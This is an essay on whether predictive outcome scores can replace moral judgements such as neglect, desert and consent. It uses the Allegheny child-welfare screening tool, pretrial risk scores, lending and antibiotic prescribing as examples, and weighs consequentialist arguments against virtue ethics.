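# Whether outcome estimates can replace moral evaluation in algorithmic decision support

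## Outcome estimates and the moral categories they stand in for

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives information or a recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. Courts, hospitals, lenders and welfare agencies use it, usually to predict something about one individual, such as the probability of a new arrest or the likely cost of a patient's care. The people who receive these predictions have traditionally had to answer moral questions, such as what someone deserves or needs, whether a person consented, or whether a caregiver failed a child. Philosophers, computer scientists and practitioners disagree about whether predictions can replace these moral judgments.

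### What a hotline screener must decide, and what the score predicts

A single call to a child-welfare hotline raises both kinds of question. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a call screener at the Department of Human Services (DHS) takes a report about a child and decides whether to screen it in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. State law requires the county to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse, so the screener has discretion only over what Pennsylvania calls general protective services, which covers neglect, truancy, substance use by parents and similar concerns. About four in five reports are of this kind, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

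Neglect is a moral category, meaning a concept that classifies a case by what someone owes, deserves or may do. McCullough and Walters (2025), in *Policy Clarification 3490-25-03*, quote the Pennsylvania regulation, under which general protective services are for a child who, among other conditions, is "without proper parental care or control". Because "proper" can't be measured, the screener needs some idea of how much care parents owe a child of that age, and must judge whether these parents fell short of it. Pennsylvania also has a category of serious physical neglect, which counts as abuse. Its definition, given in Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Definitions of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2025), includes similar words: "egregious", "appropriate" and "adequate". The same law makes an exception for injuries that result solely from causes such as bad housing or low income, where these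 are beyond the parent's control. If two children suffered the same injury in equally cold flats, the law could find abuse in one home and not the other because only one parent could have done something about the cold.

Since August 2016 the screener has also had a number from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool computes from county records. The number is an outcome estimate, which is a predicted result for a person or case, usually a probability or an expected quantity, given to a decision-maker. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the second version. They took records of children whose reports the county had investigated and added 451 facts about each child, the family and the alleged perpetrator, from sources that included child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation and behavioural-health files. They then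 fitted a statistical model, which kept 126 of those facts, to predict whether a court would order the child's removal from the home within two years. Removal is the model's prediction target, the recorded event or quantity that developers train a model to predict. Each step on the scale holds five percent of the cases, so a child with a 20 is in the five percent with the highest predicted probability of removal. If a report names several children, the screener sees the highest of their scores.

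According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the first version of the tool computed two scores per child, one for the risk of foster placement if the county screened the report in and one for the risk of a further report if it screened the report out. The screener saw only the higher score. A 15 could therefore mean a raised risk of foster placement or only that someone was likely to report the child again. The developers stopped predicting further reports at the end of 2018, partly because families in custody disputes attract many calls about the same issue. Descriptions of the tool that mention both targets still circulate.

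### How the two answers come apart

A screener at a child welfare hotline wants to know whether a child's parents are failing in the care they owe. The score gives the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. In many calls the score will match the screener's judgment, since badly neglected children are more likely to end up in foster care. But the score can also be high when the parents are providing the care they owe, or low when they aren't.

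In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) describe children who are at real risk but whom no court will remove, because a home visit or another service can reduce the danger while the family stays together. A low score for the likelihood of removal is correct for such a child, but it would be a poor reason to leave the family alone. An agency that relied on such scores would pass over the households it could help most easily.

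For the opposite case, suppose a teacher reports that a ten-year-old came to school twice without a coat. The mother has been in jail, and the family has a long history with the child-welfare office. These records may raise the score even though the report describes little that anyone would call neglect. The screener might still be right to send an investigator, but her reason would be what may happen to the child later, not anything the mother has just done or failed to do.

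*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes the screener's task as judging the likelihood of immediate danger or long-term neglect if the county takes no further action. But the developers of the Allegheny tool trained it on families that the county did investigate, so it estimates what tends to follow an investigation rather than what would happen if the county did nothing. A screener who cares only about consequences would want both estimates.

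The county does not consistently distinguish between what the model predicts and the outcome of interest. One Allegheny County DHS web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A second DHS page with the same title describes it as the chance of future out-of-home placement, which is what the model predicts.

The choice of question also affects how one grades the screeners. Allegheny County DHS (2024) reports that before the tool, screeners sent investigators out on nearly 50 percent of the reports at the bottom of the risk range and turned away a quarter of those at the top. These figures show errors only if the decision ought to follow the predicted risk. Some of the low-risk families may have been neglecting their children in ways that a visit could remedy, and in those cases the screeners were right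 to send someone. But moral judgment probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the department also found that different screeners decided inconsistently, which no account of neglect would justify. In *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, a news summary from the National Criminal Justice Association, the department's director, Erin Dalton, makes a practical case for the tool, arguing that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year on "incredibly imperfect information".

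### Other categories and their targets

The county uses removal as a proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. This practice is common. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages and lists 47 possible uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures. For eight of these, it describes what the developers meant to predict, what the model predicts instead, and which decision depends on the prediction. The table below takes three rows from that list (desert, medical need and creditworthiness) and pairs each target with a moral question. The row on consent describes a kind of software that is so far mainly a proposal.

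| Moral category | Question for the decision-maker | Prediction target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Have the parents failed in the care they owe? | Court-ordered removal within two years | Whether to investigate a family (Allegheny tool) |
| Desert | What does this person deserve for what he did? | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release before trial, and bail (COMPAS) |
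| Medical need | How badly does this patient need extra care? | Health-care costs | A place in a programme for high-risk patients (ImpactPro) |
| Consent | Has the patient agreed to this treatment? | The treatment that the patient would probably choose | Treatment of a patient who cannot speak for himself |
| Creditworthiness | Can a lender trust this person with a loan? | Repayment, or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate (Upstart) |

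Some moral categories are much closer than others to the outcomes estimated in their place. Creditworthiness is close to a forecast. A lender who asks whether an applicant is creditworthy mostly wants to know whether the applicant will repay, so an accurate estimate of repayment answers most of the question. Consent is much further from its target, because correctly predicting what a patient would have chosen does not mean that the patient chose it.

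Desert is even further from what an outcome estimate measures, because it depends on what a person has already done. Suppose an old man who has killed his business partner is very unlikely to hurt anyone again, while a teenager who steals from shops will probably go on doing so. A perfect forecast of new offences would rank the teenager far above the old man, but almost everyone would say the old man deserves more punishment. At the bail stage, where Wang and colleagues place COMPAS, the defendant has not been convicted and so deserves no punishment yet. That is also a judgement of desert, and a re-arrest score does not take it into account.

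These examples involve two gaps, and much of the technical literature concerns only one of them. Coston and colleagues call a model valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. By that standard, a model of re-arrest may fail as a model of reoffending, since the police arrest some groups more readily than others for similar conduct. Better records could in principle close this gap between the target and the outcome of interest, but not the gap between the outcome and the moral category, because even a flawless prediction of who will reoffend does not establish what anyone deserves.

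### Three degrees of replacement

An estimate can replace a moral question to different degrees. It may *inform* a moral judgement that a person then makes. It may *displace* the question, so that a person still signs the decision but in practice nobody considers whether the parents were neglectful or what the defendant deserves. Or it may *settle* the decision without anyone considering the case.

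How the Allegheny tool is used depends on the score. In the middle of the range, the estimate only informs the screener, who sees the number on a coloured bar and gets no recommendation from the county. Vaithianathan and colleagues put 72 percent of reports in this group in 2019. At the ends of the range, according to Allegheny County DHS, protocols preset the software to screen a report in if the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, and to screen it out if the score is 12 or less and there is no child under seven. Supervisors can override the preset and regularly do, although under the 2019 rules anyone who overrode a high-risk preset had to justify it in writing.

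Does a preset displace the moral question? That depends on what the supervisor does next. If she reads the allegation, thinks about what the parents owed the child and agrees with the preset, the estimate has informed her. If she confirms it unread, on a day when the office has more than eighty such decisions to make, it has displaced the question. Displacement is a fact about how people behave, and neither the design of the software nor an official assurance that it supports professional judgement can establish whether it happens. There is some evidence that it happens less than critics fear: child-welfare workers attend to extreme scores but seldom change their decisions to match them, as Wildeman (2026) found in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

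An estimate settles a decision only when somebody sets a threshold, the value at which the recommended action changes, and lets the software act on it. The software is then no longer decision support in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues quote the lending company Upstart as claiming that roughly three-quarters of its loans are fully automated, and the makers of Velogica, a life-insurance tool, as claiming that people underwrite fewer than five percent of applications. These are sales claims, but there is no obvious reason to doubt them. Allegheny County gives its score a much smaller role. Its investigators never see the score, so it cannot inform their later judgement about whether to take a child from home.

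### Consequentialism and virtue ethics

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts or rules depends only on the value of their outcomes. A consequentialist can still use words like "neglect" and "desert". She justifies these categories by the effects of using them, for example that children are safer where parents have recognised duties and that people offend less where punishment follows the offence. Most consequentialists also distinguish the criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from the decision procedure, which is how a person should choose. They can consistently believe that outcomes alone make an investigation right and that screeners will get better outcomes by thinking about neglect than by calculating. Consequentialism also doesn't commit anyone to a particular score. A score that predicts removal within two years, for example, predicts a court order,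 and whether that order is good or bad depends on how the child's life then goes.

Virtue ethics is a family of views that explain right action through good character and practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and act well on it. On this account, "neglectful" is a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. A person learns to apply it through experience and correction, much as a doctor learns to see that a patient is ill. Moral evaluation, which means judging what ought to be done by applying moral categories and weighing moral considerations, is then part of acting well and cannot be delegated the way arithmetic can. Virtue ethicists do care about results. A screener who took no interest in what happened to the children would lack compassion, and a wise screener would want to know how likely each outcome was.

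### Where the two views part

Part of the disagreement is philosophical, and no trial or data set will resolve it. If consequentialists are right, an accurate enough estimate of everything valuable in the outcome would, in principle, make a separate moral evaluation unnecessary. If virtue ethicists are right, the screener with a perfect forecast would still have to ask whether these parents had wronged their child, and whether it would be fair to treat them as suspects for something they have not yet done.

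Much of the rest is an empirical question. If moral categories matter only as a means to good outcomes, it is important to know whether professionals who use them get better results than a formula does, or whether the two do better together. The comparison also bears on virtue ethicists' claim that experience trains people to see what matters. If experienced screeners, judges and doctors turn out to be erratic, practical wisdom begins to look like an ideal that few working professionals reach.

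It is also unclear how much moral evaluation an estimate removes. People in Allegheny County chose court-ordered removal as the outcome to predict and set the threshold for the high-risk protocol at 18, which trades needless investigations against missed children. On one reading, the tool has only moved the moral judgement from the screener to the people who designed and configured it. Whether this is an improvement is disputed, because a designer's choice is easier to inspect than a screener's but applies to thousands of families the designer never meets.

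A counselling client may want advice from someone who has understood her situation, and a patient may want his doctor to ask about his preferences rather than predict them, even if the prediction would be right. A consequentialist can count these wishes among the outcomes, but the estimates in actual use may not include them. Being understood may also matter less to the client once the counsellor treats it as a quantity to maximise.

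All of this assumes that the machine predicts and a person evaluates. If a machine could also weigh moral considerations, meaning facts that count morally for or against an action, such as a promise or a refusal, the argument that prediction leaves something out would be much weaker against that machine. Its legitimacy, meaning its standing to make a decision that others have reason to accept, would still be in question. Even for systems that only predict, Wang and colleagues would treat any automated decision about a person based on a forecast of that person's future as illegitimate by default, until the developer justifies how it avoids the flaws they list. However good the machine's judgement, a family visited by an investigator could reasonably ask who gave it a role in the decision.

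## Consequentialist arguments for and against deciding by predicted outcomes

Consequentialism looks friendlier than virtue ethics to the idea that estimates could replace moral judgement. For the child-welfare screener, the argument goes like this:

1. What the screener ought to do depends only on how good or bad the outcomes of her options are.
2. The tool estimates those outcomes more accurately than she does.
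3. If she also asks whether the parents were neglectful, her answer either leaves the decision where the estimate put it or changes it.
4. If it leaves the decision alone, the question was idle. If it changes the decision, it moves her from an option with a better expected outcome to one with a worse.
5. So the moral question never helps, and whenever it makes a difference it costs somebody well-being.

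Formulas often predict recorded events better than professionals do, so critics can't just dismiss the claim about accuracy. The claim that only outcomes matter needs more defence. One reason for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody can change the past, so only the future is worth worrying about. On this reasoning, judgements about past neglect or what people deserve are useful only for predicting or influencing what happens next.

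J. J. C. Smart adds the charge that following moral rules regardless of consequences can be heartless. In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he argues that any such rule will, in some possible case, require people to allow misery they could have prevented. In his example, a man on a desert island promises a dying companion to give the companion's gold to a jockey club. Nobody else knows of the promise, and when the man gets home he gives the gold to a hospital that badly needs an X-ray machine. Smart doubts that anyone could condemn him without being heartless. A screener who leaves a child in danger because the parents have done nothing strictly wrong is open to the same charge.

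### Praise and blame as instruments

Someone might object that moral categories do more than guide decisions. A mother who hears that she neglected her child may be ashamed and change, and other parents learn what people expect of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes a broadly Kantian account that justifies this kind of blame on the grounds that the person freely chose what she did. Smart justifies it by its effects, since blaming someone is itself an action with consequences.

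Smart borrows a distinction from Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, between the usefulness of an action and the usefulness of praising or blaming it. An enemy submarine commander who fights with skill and courage does great harm, but the sailor who captures him may do well to honour him, because the sailor's own crew will then try to match those qualities. A blacksmith who leaves out one nail may start the chain of accidents that loses a kingdom. The omission was very wrong in Smart's sense of the word, but severe blame would achieve little except to make the blacksmith so nervous that he shoes the next horses worse. Smart calls the search for the one responsible person "a piece of metaphysical nonsense" and would ask instead whom it would be useful to blame.

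On this view, the screener must decide whether to send an investigator and, separately, whether anyone should tell the parents that they have failed their child. Ordinary talk of neglect does not separate these decisions, but each depends on its own expected effects, which software could in principle estimate.

But blame changes behaviour largely because most people don't think of it as a tool for doing so. Smart observes that "wicked" carries far more force than "likely to be very harmful", partly because people who use the word half believe in something like a stain on the soul. He thinks a utilitarian may find it useful to go along with them. If an agency announced that it called parents neglectful whenever a model predicted that the word would improve their behaviour, the parents would have little reason to feel ashamed. So even on Smart's account, somebody probably has to keep asking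 sincerely whether the parents failed in their duties.

### The formulas

The argument for replacement relies on the idea of a better expected outcome. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write this idea out as a formula. According to act consequentialism, which judges each action by its own consequences, the best action $a^*$ is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(c \mid a)}[v(c)]$$

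Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the person, and $c$ is one possible course of events. Card and Smith stress that $c$ covers everything that follows from the action, however remote. $p(c \mid a)$ is the probability that $c$ follows if she does $a$, and the value function $v(c)$ gives a higher number the better things go. The expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, is the sum of the values of all possible courses of events, each multiplied by its probability. "Arg max" picks the action with the highest expected value.

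To show how the future enters, they divide time into steps:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}_{p(s_{t+1} \mid a)}[v(s_{t+1})]$$

The term $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world at time $t+1$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later states count. If $\gamma$ is 1, a harm in fifty years counts as much as a harm tomorrow, and if it is 0, only the state right after the action counts.

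Suppose a screener can either investigate a family or screen the report out, and only the next two years matter. An investigation upsets the family in the first year, which counts as −4. Serious harm to the child, which counts as −100, could occur only in the second year, with a probability of 10 percent if the screener investigates and 16 percent otherwise. Without discounting, investigating has an expected value of −4 + 0.10 × (−100) = −14, and screening out has 0.16 × (−100) = −16, so the screener should investigate. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time in this invented example.

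| Change | Investigate | Screen out | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (discount factor 1) | −14 | −16 | Investigate |
| Discount factor 0.5 | −9 | −8 | Screen out |
| Distress of a visit counts as −8 | −18 | −16 | Screen out |
| Risk without a visit is 13 percent | −14 | −13 | Screen out |
| Visits also cost other families 3 in the second year | −17 | −16 | Screen out |

The two options are close here. If the risk without a visit were 60 percent, none of the other changes would reverse the decision, so the case for following the estimate is stronger at the extremes of the scale than in the middle. But a predictive tool supplies only probabilities, and the Allegheny score doesn't supply the two needed for this comparison. People have to supply the values and the discount factor, and Card and Smith say that reasonable people may disagree about these and about the probabilities.

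Rule consequentialism ranks whole policies instead of single actions:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, v(s_{t+1})\right]$$

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state of the world, and $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies. The expectation is taken over the sequence of actions the policy would produce and the states they would lead to. For example, a preset that screens in every family with a high score is a policy. The two formulas can disagree over the harm to other families listed in the table. A single visit based on weak evidence may not change anyone's habits, but if such visits were a known practice, some parents might keep their children away from doctors and teachers who could report them. Each visit could then look worthwhile on its own even though the policy did more harm than good.

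Smart rejects rule consequentialism as "rule worship". He asks why anyone should follow a rule meant to promote human happiness when breaking it would do more good. A human screener can break a rule when she sees that it does harm, but a software threshold allows no exceptions unless its designers let someone override it. Anyone who installs one is therefore choosing a policy, whatever moral theory they hold.

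The formula for policies closely resembles one that engineers use in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Card and Smith advise against using this method to find the best policy for complex social problems. Reinforcement learning has done well in games and online advertising, where the environment is stable, the possible actions are few, the reward is clear and data are plentiful. They expect none of these conditions in most areas of policy. Learning by trial can also harm people. For example, a bank that lent to some applicants at random to learn who repays could ruin those who couldn't afford the loan.

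### Why a consequentialist need not decide by consequences

Even when every number is known, the formula gives only a criterion of rightness, and the screener may still need a different decision procedure. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that practical objections to act utilitarianism fail because critics confuse the two. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, associates the distinction with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. Hare held that people should think morally at two levels, following firm principles in everyday life and reasoning about consequences when those principles conflict or when choosing which to adopt. Hooker likewise argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

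Railton (1984) distinguishes two views in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people should work out at each choice which act would do the most good. Objective consequentialism is only the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Railton accepts the objective view and rejects the subjective one. In an emergency, someone who stops to calculate will act too late. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will talk himself out of it. Railton also imagines a demon who punishes humanity unless people think like Kantians. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, but their theory of what makes acts right could still be true.

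Railton's example of Juan is closer to the screener's situation. Juan and his wife Linda have a commuting marriage and meet every other week. One week she seems low, and he makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly but should still be the sort of man who acts this way. If he could bring himself to stay at home and donate the fare, he would be less devoted to Linda and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and he might do less good over his lifetime.

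The argument for replacement includes the harm done when a moral category changes a decision for the worse, but it leaves out the other effects of having people who think in moral terms. A screener who cares whether parents have failed a child may ask a caller questions that she wouldn't ask if only the score counted. Some of the answers may protect children whose scores are low. If so, the same moral thinking that makes a few decisions worse could make many others better.

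However, Railton only supposes that Juan's devotion has good results, and the screener's may not. He treats the choice of decision procedure as an empirical question and warns against attachment to any procedure regardless of its results. That warning applies to thinking about neglect as much as to calculation. Unlike Juan, an agency may also be able to divide the work between a score that determines which families to visit and an investigator who visits them and thinks about what the parents owed.

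Many of the usual arguments for following rules also depend on human weakness. Smart describes a man who has informally promised to take the worse paid of two jobs and is now tempted by the other. He will probably underestimate the harm of breaking his promise and overestimate the good he could do in the better-paid job, so he may do better to follow the rule of keeping promises. A statistical model would not benefit personally from either choice. If calculation is dangerous because of bias, a consequentialist might have software do it rather than abandon it.

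Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, concludes that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics are intractable, which roughly means that the computing time or memory they need grows too fast with the size of the problem. He illustrates this with a salad bar of 30 ingredients, some of which taste good alone but terrible together. Finding the best salad would require comparing 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second. A county that could offer a family any mixture of 30 services would face the same number of packages. A tool that compares two options over two years avoids this difficulty by ignoring most of what matters to the full calculation. Like a screener's idea of neglect, the tool is a shortcut, and a consequentialist has to find out which of the two leads to better lives.

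### Disagreement about value

To find that out, she needs a value function, and consequentialists don't agree on one. The usual utilitarian choice adds up the well-being of everyone who counts:

$$v(s) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} w_e(s)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of individuals and $w_e(s)$ is the well-being of individual $e$ in state $s$. Card and Smith doubt that anyone can measure well-being in a way that allows fair comparisons between people, let alone estimate it for worlds that don't yet exist. A plain sum also ignores distribution. Two people with 5 units each come out level with a pair in which one has 10 and the other nothing. Utilitarians can soften this result by assuming that money does less for people the more they have. If well-being were the square root of income, two households with incomes of 50 would have a total of about 14, against 10 for a pair with incomes of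 100 and 0. That adjustment still favours equality only as far as it raises the total.

Other critics object that philosophers who claimed an impartial view have often presumed to know what was best for others, sometimes while excusing colonialism. Card and Smith conclude that nobody can supply a value function that everyone would accept, and that advocating one is a political act. An agency that adopts an estimate as its measure of a good outcome has therefore made a political choice, even if its staff consider it technical.

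Railton's tentative list of things good in themselves includes not only happiness but also knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty, each with some weight. A calculation of outcomes can therefore include part of what moral categories protect. If respect is valuable in itself, treating blameless parents as suspects counts as a bad outcome even when it does them no further harm. This strategy has a limit because, as Smart points out, any ethical doctrine would become utilitarian if "the state of having just kept a promise" could count as a good consequence. By the same reasoning, a consequentialist who wrote "nobody gets worse than he deserves" into the value function would have conceded most of what the defenders of desert wanted.

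### People outside the estimate

Many computer scientists have responded to moral doubts about predictive tools by testing the tools for fairness between groups. If a lender uses a model to choose among older and younger applicants, demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. Equal calibration requires that, among applicants with similar predicted chances of repaying, the same share of each group repays.

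Card and Smith argue that fairness tests such as demographic parity, which compare results, are a severely restricted form of consequentialism. The tests cover only the people the lender makes decisions about, not their families or neighbours. They explicitly count only the immediate consequences of each decision, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, and a single statistic is the only thing given moral value. A loan can pay for an education or end in bankruptcy, and a lender can satisfy demographic parity without knowing which is more common.

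This criticism doesn't show that any of the tests does harm, and Card and Smith allow that the people who devised them may have hoped for wider benefits. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) regards fairness metrics as diagnostics at best, which may alert people to discrimination in the larger system but which nobody should treat as constraints to satisfy. The criticism largely doesn't apply to metrics used this way.

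Outcome estimates are narrow in the same way as fairness tests. A removal score covers one child for two years. It leaves out the child's later life, the other families who need the same investigator, and neighbours who may stop trusting the school that made the report. A consequentialist who accepts Card and Smith's criticism of fairness tests has to apply it to the scores too.

### Consequences nobody can foresee

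Card and Smith see no obvious moral reason to count future people for less, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time, which makes distant outcomes harder to estimate. Smart assumed that the remote effects of most actions die away or cancel out. On this assumption, a man thinking of seducing his neighbour's wife needn't consider that a remote descendant of the affair might do humanity great good, since a descendant who does great harm is just as likely.

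In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman questioned whether anyone is entitled to assume that the unforeseeable consequences of an act cancel out. Small actions affect when people meet and conceive children, and therefore who comes to exist. The effects continue through everything those people and their descendants do, so the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. If rightness depends on all the consequences, people have very little idea which of their acts are right.

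Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that this argument fails for many ordinary choices. If there is no reason to think that the unforeseeable effects favour one option over another, they add the same amount to each option's expected value, so people can choose based on the foreseeable effects. She found a harder problem in cases where people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

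The distinction matters in the screener's example. Suppose each option carries the same small chance of some distant good worth 1,000,000. The chances cancel out, so investigating is still better by 2. But if screening out raised the chance of that good by two in a million, the advantage would disappear. Nobody has any reason to suspect such a difference for a single phone call, but people can think of many conflicting reasons to suspect one for a national policy that changes how often the state separates children from their parents.

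None of this favours the screener over the tool, since a decision based on neglect has just as many unforeseeable effects. But it weakens the claim that the tool estimates outcomes better. People can check a model only against events they later observe, so a good record at predicting removals is little evidence that the model would be good at predicting everything that matters.

### Detention for predicted crime

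A consequentialist can accept these difficulties and hope for better estimates, but people who believe in desert and rights think better estimates would not be enough. Suppose a court holds a man before trial because a model gives him a 60 percent chance of committing a violent crime if released. The court has not convicted him of anything, and he can still decide not to attack anyone. If the model is accurate, 40 of every 100 people with his score would not commit a violent crime if released.

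Narayanan describes pretrial detention based on risk as a form of "precrime", which confines people to prevent future crimes rather than to punish past ones. Critics argue that it weakens the state's commitment to treating people as responsible agents. Narayanan considers this debate worth having but does not take a side. He also points out that the objection doesn't depend on racial disparity in the scores. A model with equal error rates for every group would still lead courts to detain people for things they had not done.

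Card and Smith describe duty-based theories as constraints on the set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions or policies. A right against preventive detention would remove that option from $\mathcal{A}$ before anyone compares values. A consequentialist keeps the option but counts the detention as a serious harm. The two views may agree in almost every real case, but they disagree about whether preventing enough murders would justify the detention.

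The consequentialist can reply that a ban may well have the best results, because detention makes people lose their jobs and homes, frightens others who may be next, and gives officials a power they could abuse. She can also claim to respect persons. Railton says that consequentialists do this by giving every person's good an equal claim. He adds that for every person whom consequentialists would wrongly use, there is someone whom their opponents would fail to help. Here, those people would be the man's likely victims. She might also point to quarantine, in which states confine people who have done nothing wrong. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an infected traveller can't choose to stop being infectious, whereas the defendant can choose not to commit a crime.

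Critics can also describe cases in which an injustice would not have its usual harmful effects. Smart discusses one by H. J. McCloskey, in which a sheriff can prevent riots that would kill hundreds of people only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Smart first replies that people might find out and lose confidence in the law. McCloskey then supposes that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. Smart accepts that a consistent utilitarian must frame the man. He is unhappy with this conclusion, but he is also unhappy with letting hundreds of people die, and he suspects that no ethical system will satisfy all of anyone's moral feelings.

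He adds that a person who could bring himself to frame the man would be dangerous, and that a utilitarian might prefer to live among people too squeamish to do it. This gives consequentialists a reason of their own to resist automatic detention. Judges' reluctance to jail people for crimes they haven't committed is a safeguard when the forecast is wrong or an official has misused the system. An agency that let software order detention above a set score would lose that safeguard.

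### Antibiotics and future patients

Doctors who prescribe antimicrobials, the drugs that kill bacteria or stop them growing, also have to weigh one person's interests against those of strangers. Each use can help resistant bacteria evolve, and later patients suffer when the drug no longer works. Bolton, Badea and colleagues (2022) report in *Developing moral AI to support antimicrobial decision making* that resistance killed more people in 2019 than HIV or malaria did. They want decision-support software to balance the patient's needs against those of present and future society. At present doctors often have to decide without knowing which drug the infection will respond to, or whether the patient would recover without one.

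They apply Jeremy Bentham's felicific calculus, a checklist for adding up pleasures and pains, to the decision to start treatment. They assign a highly positive value to intensity, since the drug may save a life, and a positive one to duration. They rate certainty and nearness in time as neutral for lack of information, and assign no value to two further items. For extent, the number of people affected, they enter an "immense negative utility", because resistance may harm everyone. They conclude that treatment would be justified only for a "utility monster", an imaginary being who gets vastly more well-being from things than anyone else.

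Taken literally, this means that doctors should almost never prescribe antimicrobials. The mistake is to compare one patient's benefit with the harm from everybody's prescriptions combined. An expected-value calculation would count only the harm that each course of treatment adds. Suppose a billion courses together take 10 million years of life from future patients, or 0.01 years per course. A patient with pneumonia who has a 5 percent chance of gaining twenty years from the drug can expect to gain one year, a hundred times the loss to others. A patient whose chance of the same gain is one in 10,000 can expect to gain only 0.002 years, so a doctor who counted everyone would not prescribe the drug, even though this patient could expect to benefit slightly. These figures are invented, but Bolton and colleagues suggest that AI models could help with the real ones by estimating how likely a drug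 is to work and how much it will add to resistance.

Recommendations also depend on the choice of value function. Bolton and colleagues favour maximising the average happiness of people now alive. They also want the software to consider future society, but their standard, applied strictly, gives no weight to someone born in 2050 who dies of a resistant infection. A hospital using this standard would prescribe antibiotics more freely than one that counted future patients equally, even if both used the same model.

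Uniform treatment also encourages resistance, so Bolton and colleagues want prescribing to vary. The formula for policies allows this because a policy can assign actions at random. The best policy might then give different drugs to two patients with the same infection, and one patient could do worse for reasons unrelated to his own case.

British doctors have an official duty to make the care of the patient their primary concern. Bolton and colleagues expect that one model would estimate the benefit and risk to the patient, another would estimate the growth of resistance, and a further function would have to combine the two. Whoever sets the weights in that function decides how much of a patient's chance of recovery a doctor may give up for the benefit of other people. Clinicians already have to justify disputed decisions, and Bolton and colleagues think the developers of such systems will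 probably need to do the same.

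## Virtue-based arguments for keeping moral judgement

Virtue ethicists doubt that good people decide by comparing quantities. Setting one weight for the patient and another for everyone else assumes that a good doctor does decide this way, in which case software could make the comparison once someone had set the weights. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes two ways of doing moral philosophy. In the more common one, philosophers look for principles of right conduct and then define virtue as a disposition to follow them. In the Aristotelian tradition, they first ask how a virtuous person sees a situation and use the answer to work out what right conduct is. If the second approach is correct, nobody can write down the right answers independently of good judgement and then check whether an estimate matches them.

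### How practical wisdom works

Suppose a clerk at an open counter in a benefits office is interviewing a man who has lost control of his bladder after an operation. Twenty people are queuing behind him. The form has a question about how often he has accidents. He lowers his voice and says he would rather not answer.

The clerk first has to notice what matters. A clerk thinking only about the form will notice a blank field, but a wiser one will notice the glance at the queue. McDowell calls this the perception of saliences. Several facts about a situation could each move a decent person to act, and which one stands out to them shows their character. In his example, someone misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. He knew about both, and his idea of how to live explains why he acted on the friend's trouble.

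Next she has to describe what she sees. Both "uncooperative" and "humiliated" fit the man's behaviour, but they call for different responses. Then she deliberates about whether to take him to a private room, hand him a pen or skip the question. Skipping it would spare him embarrassment now but might cost him money he has a right to. A private room would take time from the people behind him, who have claims too. McDowell argues that kindness therefore can't be a separate skill. Someone who was merely gentle with people's feelings would sometimes ignore other people's rights, so full kindness requires fairness, and by the same reasoning each virtue requires all the others.

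Finally, the clerk acts, and acting well depends partly on the feeling with which she does it. If she sighs as she leads the man to the private room, she has done the right thing badly. Aristotle distinguished virtue from continence, which is doing the right thing despite wanting to do something else.

McDowell's explanation of that difference is very unlike the formulas for expected value. If a courageous soldier weighed the danger against his reasons for staying, he might feel an urge to run in proportion to that weight, which would make him no different from a soldier who merely controlled himself. McDowell concludes that the courageous soldier cares about his life, but his reasons for staying silence the danger rather than outweigh it, so he does not see it as any reason to run here and now.

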